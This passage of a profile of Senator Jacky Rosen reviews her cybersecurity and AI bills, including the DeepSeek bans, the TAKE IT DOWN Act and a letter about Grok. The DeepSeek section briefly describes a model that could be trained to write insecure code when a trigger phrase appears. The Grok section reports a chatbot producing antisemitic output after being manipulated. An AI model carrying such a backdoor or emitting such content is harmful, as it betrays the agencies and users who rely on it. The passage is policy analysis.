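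LegiList's *Cyber Ready Workforce Act* summarises a version of the bill from the 2019–2020 Congress. Rosen and Blackburn introduced another in February 2022, and a further Senate version followed in July 2024. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers renew push for Labor Department-backed cyber apprenticeship grants* reported that the earlier attempts had stalled in the Senate, and presented the House sponsors, Lee and the Pennsylvania Republican Brian Fitzpatrick, as an addition in 2026. But ProPublica's *Cyber Ready Workforce Act* shows that the House had its own version in February 2022, so a House companion bill is unlikely to make much difference by itself.

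Committee seats explain only part of the bill's failure. Because it concerns the Labor Department, the Senate sent it to the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, where Rosen no longer sits. But the bill also did not advance in 2022, when she was on that committee and her party controlled the Senate. The Building Blocks of STEM Act, which became law, shifted focus within programmes the NSF already ran. This bill would create a new programme and need new money, which suggests that cost matters too.

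The committee does not appear to have acted on the 2026 version. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, it will lapse and Rosen will have to reintroduce it. She would then be in the majority, as she was in 2022.

### Health care, veterans' data, a cyber reserve and broadband

In 2025 Rosen introduced a bill with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, to strengthen cybersecurity in the health care system. She has also proposed a civilian cybersecurity reserve that would give the Defense Department outside specialists to call on when it needed extra help. Like the apprenticeship bill, both proposals address a shortage of skilled people, for whom hospitals and the military compete with private firms.

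Rosen has had more success with veterans' records than with most of her cybersecurity work. Her Senate office reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs has carried out her bipartisan law to protect veterans' personal information, but it gives no measure of whether the data is safer.

Rosen was also part of the bipartisan group of senators who negotiated the final Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021. According to her CES biography, she helped write the law's broadband section, which aimed to make high-speed internet available and affordable. She sits on the Commerce Committee, which handles telecommunications. Neither her office nor CES identifies the provisions she wrote, so her contribution is hard to separate from those of the other negotiators.

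## Bills and public positions on artificial intelligence

In February 2025 Rosen sponsored a bill to remove a Chinese chatbot from federal computers. Over the next year she cosponsored a matching bill for federal contractors, supported a law against sexual deepfakes, and questioned a White House official about the AI the government was buying.

### The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, startled Silicon Valley in early 2025 with a cheap model that performed about as well as American ones. Anyone could use it through the company's chatbot or download it and run it elsewhere. On 27 February, Rosen and two Republicans, Jon Husted of Ohio and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, introduced S. 765, a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. About two dozen House members from both parties had introduced a bill of the same name earlier that month, according to FedScoop's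 *Senate bill targets DeepSeek ban from government devices*.

The U.S. Senate's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) covers "the DeepSeek application" and any successor application or service from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, or from any entity High Flyer owns. Renaming the app therefore would not avoid the ban.

The bill would give the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, 60 days to write standards requiring executive agencies to remove the application from their information technology. OMB would have to consult the Defense Department, the director of national intelligence, the federal cybersecurity agency and the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing. The bill sets no deadline for agencies to finish the removal and no penalty if they don't.

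OMB would also have to allow exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security researchers. These make sense, since a researcher, for example, can hardly find out what an app does with people's data without running it. Any agency using an exception would have to document how it was reducing the risk. But "national security interests and activities" is a broad phrase, and OMB would decide what it covered.

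Rosen's bill closely follows the 2022 law that removed TikTok from federal devices, with a different app and owner. That law is a reasonable precedent, but as a result, almost nothing in the bill is specific to AI.

Rosen's office argued for the bill by claiming in *Senators Rosen, Husted, & Ricketts Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2025) that DeepSeek's data was going directly to the Chinese government and its intelligence agencies, but it offered no evidence. By May, the office was making the more cautious claim that Chinese law requires the company to share the data it collects. This claim is enough to justify the bill, because an agency shouldn't put sensitive documents where a rival government can demand them.

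The Senate sent S. 765 to the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, where Rosen no longer sits. The bill apparently had not become law by August 2026, when the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by the law firm Steptoe, showed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted. A similar ban could still have passed as part of a larger law, such as the annual defense law, which has included several of Rosen's House amendments.

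### The bill on federal contractors

Private companies do much of the government's work, often on their own computers. S. 765 would cover some of these computers because it uses an existing legal definition of information technology, which includes equipment that a federal contract requires a company to use. It would not cover a contractor's ordinary office laptop, even if an employee used DeepSeek on it to finish a report.

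On 7 May 2025 Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the Protection Against Foreign Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Act to close that gap. Cassidy's and Rosen's offices each named their own senator first in their press release headlines, but the U.S. Senate's *S. 1638* (2025) lists Cassidy as the sponsor and Rosen as the cosponsor.

Rosen and Senator Bill Cassidy introduced a bill that would bar companies with an active federal contract from using DeepSeek for any part of the contract work, according to *Cassidy, Rosen Introduce Legislation to Protect Sensitive Federal Data from DeepSeek* (2025), from Cassidy's office. An engineering firm designing a pier for the Navy, for instance, couldn't use it to summarise the Navy's documents. The ban as described would not stop the same firm from using DeepSeek for a private customer.

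The commerce secretary, after consulting the defense secretary, could waive the ban case by case for national security or research. This is stricter than S. 765, under which OMB would write general exceptions in advance. The commerce secretary would also have to report to Congress on threats from AI platforms in China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, the only provision that covers platforms other than DeepSeek.

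In *Rosen, Cassidy Introduce Legislation to Protect Sensitive Federal Data from CCP-Owned DeepSeek*, Senator Jacky Rosen's office again called her the Senate's only former computer programmer and mentioned her bill for a civilian cybersecurity reserve, which had become law. But her argument for barring federal contractors from using DeepSeek required no technical background, and Cassidy, a doctor, made much the same argument about sensitive data.

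The contractor bill went to the Commerce Committee, on which Rosen sits. Her membership doesn't seem to have helped the bill, because the American Institute of Physics page *Protection Against Foreign Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* lists no action after the bill's introduction.

### DeepSeek's app and its downloadable model

When an official enters a question or attaches a file in DeepSeek's app, it goes to the company's servers. Employees there might read it, the Chinese government might demand it, or a hacker might steal it. Before Rosen introduced her bill, researchers at the security firm Wiz had already found a flaw at DeepSeek that exposed sensitive internal data, according to FedScoop.

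DeepSeek publishes its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training and uses to produce answers. An agency can download the weights and run the model on its own computers, disconnected from the internet, without sending DeepSeek anything. If an American cloud company runs the model instead, the agency's questions go to that company.

The remaining danger is that a developer could train a model to give slanted answers about Chinese politics, or to write insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Nobody can reliably find such behaviour by inspecting the weights, and ordinary tests may never include the phrase that triggers it.

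Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raised this problem with the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, when he asked "what sort of back doors would be possible" if people trained models on chips and software that Americans did not trust (*Senate Hearing 119-143*). OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, and Altman gave no example of a back door, but the concern is technically sound.

S. 765 clearly covers DeepSeek's app. Whether it covers the downloaded model is unclear, because a file of weights is not obviously an "application or service", and OMB would have to decide. Cassidy's office describes the contractor ban as covering DeepSeek and "any successor application", which leaves the same uncertainty. Both bills clearly address the risk of sending data to DeepSeek, but they do not clearly address the risk of relying on a model that DeepSeek trained. Neither ban would stop an agency or a contractor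 from switching to another Chinese company's app or model.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Rosen had a smaller part in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which did become law. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, led it in the Senate, and Rosen signed on as an original cosponsor when they introduced it. Her office's *Bipartisan Bill Rosen Helped Introduce to Combat Explicit Deepfakes Passes Congress* describes her role fairly.

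The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent and the House by 409 votes to 2, Deseret News reported, and Donald Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The law makes it a federal crime to "knowingly publish" intimate images of people without their consent, or to threaten to do so. This covers real photographs as well as deepfakes, which someone can make from an ordinary picture of a clothed person.

The law's criminal provisions took effect immediately, but social media companies and similar websites had until May 2026 to set up a way for victims to report images. Once a victim reports an image, the platform must remove it within 48 hours and try to delete copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements.

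Critics, including the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected to the short deadline and broad wording. They feared that to avoid liability, platforms would rely on automated filters and delete lawful material, such as news reports, protest images and LGBTQ content.

The argument for a short deadline is that people can copy an image many times in a day, so a careful decision two weeks later does little to help the victim. Rosen argued that the lack of protections had put "far too many people at risk" and that the law would hold social media sites accountable.

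The critics are right that platforms have an incentive to delete reported material without investigating. A platform with thousands of reports and 48 hours to act will often find deletion cheaper, and the law shields platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. But the removal duty applies only to intimate images, so most other speech is at risk only if someone files a mistaken or false report and the platform doesn't check it.

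Platforms have had to meet the deadline for only about six months, a short time for judging enforcement. A fair test would count how often platforms delete lawful images and how often they miss valid reports. The total number of images removed won't settle the dispute, because a well-run system and an overcautious one would both remove many.

### Grok and the AI that the government buys

Rosen asked her most detailed questions about how a company builds and tests AI in a letter about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and repeated an antisemitic phrase more than 100 times in an hour. Rosen and James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, led the letter to Musk, and 14 other members of Congress signed it. Musk had blamed the chatbot for being "too eager to please and be manipulated", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

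The letter, reproduced in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) from Senator Hickenlooper's office, asked what xAI did to limit antisemitic material in its training data and how it tested updates before release. It also asked whether those tests had given any warning and, if so, why the company had released the updates anyway.

The lawmakers also asked what checks xAI had put in place after an incident in May, when Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. xAI had blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody would be able to change Grok's prompts, the standing instructions it receives, without a review. Rosen once maintained a bank's systems and would know why companies control who can change a running program, but the letter had 16 signatures and doesn't show who proposed the question.

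Rosen raised Grok again in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, appeared before a Commerce subcommittee. According to *Senate Hearing 119-284*, she said xAI had answered none of the letter's questions and asked Kratsios to commit to keeping AI that promotes antisemitism out of federal agencies. Kratsios promised to follow Trump's executive order, which requires the government to buy "truth seeking and accurate" models, and Rosen replied, "That is not the answer."

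Her office published the exchange under the title *During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit*. The title is accurate, since Kratsios never gave her the yes or no she wanted, but he did agree that Grok's antisemitic statements were not truth-seeking or accurate. Rosen would have learned more by asking whether the administration would test Grok against its own standard and stop using it if it failed.

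### Rosen's general remarks on AI

At the same hearing, Rosen complained that the administration's AI plan neglected fiber-optic cable, which carries data between the large computing centres that run AI. She cited a forecast that the United States would need more than 370 million miles of fiber by the end of the decade, up from 159 million. Recalling her years as a software developer, she said, "We could not even imagine the types of technology that we have today."

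Rosen opened her questions by arguing that the government couldn't build an AI workforce while eliminating the agencies meant to train it. Kratsios later agreed that fiber was important. When Rosen then asked about cuts to programmes that had been laying fiber across Nevada, Kratsios answered that other kinds of internet connection could be cheaper. Her point about AI and fiber was therefore also a defence of the broadband spending she had helped negotiate in 2021.

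In January 2026 Rosen moderated a panel at the CES trade show with Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico and Gary Peters of Michigan, both Democrats on the Commerce Committee. Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026) reported that she asked how lawmakers could promote innovation while deciding where AI needed guardrails. She ended by asking about bias in systems trained on historical data.

To show how such bias arises, Luján had cited research on leukemia treatments that showed good results overall but no improvement for Hispanic and Native American children, who were largely missing from the trials. An AI system trained on the same records could repeat the mistake for many more patients. Peters replied to Rosen that the government needed to know what data had gone into the AI systems it used.

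As moderator, Rosen mostly asked questions. *At CES 2026, Rosen Leads Senate Panel on Emerging Technologies* (Senator Jacky Rosen's office, 2026) quotes her as saying that innovation could make the country "safer, more accessible, and more affordable", a claim few would dispute. She also discussed AI on a University of Nevada, Reno podcast for small businesses. Its summary, *Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada* (Bindrup, Kittusamy and Farrar, 2025), lists AI among the topics but doesn't describe her views.

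### State AI laws and the most capable models

In July 2025 Rosen joined 98 other senators in voting to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it, according to Roth Jackson's *Senate Overwhelmingly Rejects AI Regulation Moratorium*. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* credits the amendment that removed it to Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, Rosen's partner on the cybersecurity apprenticeship bill.

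Rosen's own views are hard to infer from a position that 99 senators shared. She might want states to regulate AI freely, or she might accept national rules in place of state laws but oppose banning state laws without a replacement.

The Spokesman-Review reported that Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, after Congress had twice declined to override those laws. Democrats introduced a bill in 2026 to reverse the order. Senator Chris Murphy's office named Chris Coons, Tammy Duckworth, Lisa Blunt Rochester and Andy Kim among the bill's supporters, but not Rosen. Her absence from the list doesn't show that she opposes the bill, since senators leave their names off many bills they would vote for.

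Rosen has said even less about the most capable AI models. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Rosen does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill or the dangers it addresses. If she stays on the Commerce Committee, where Democrats will have the majority from January 2027, she may soon have to vote on such proposals.
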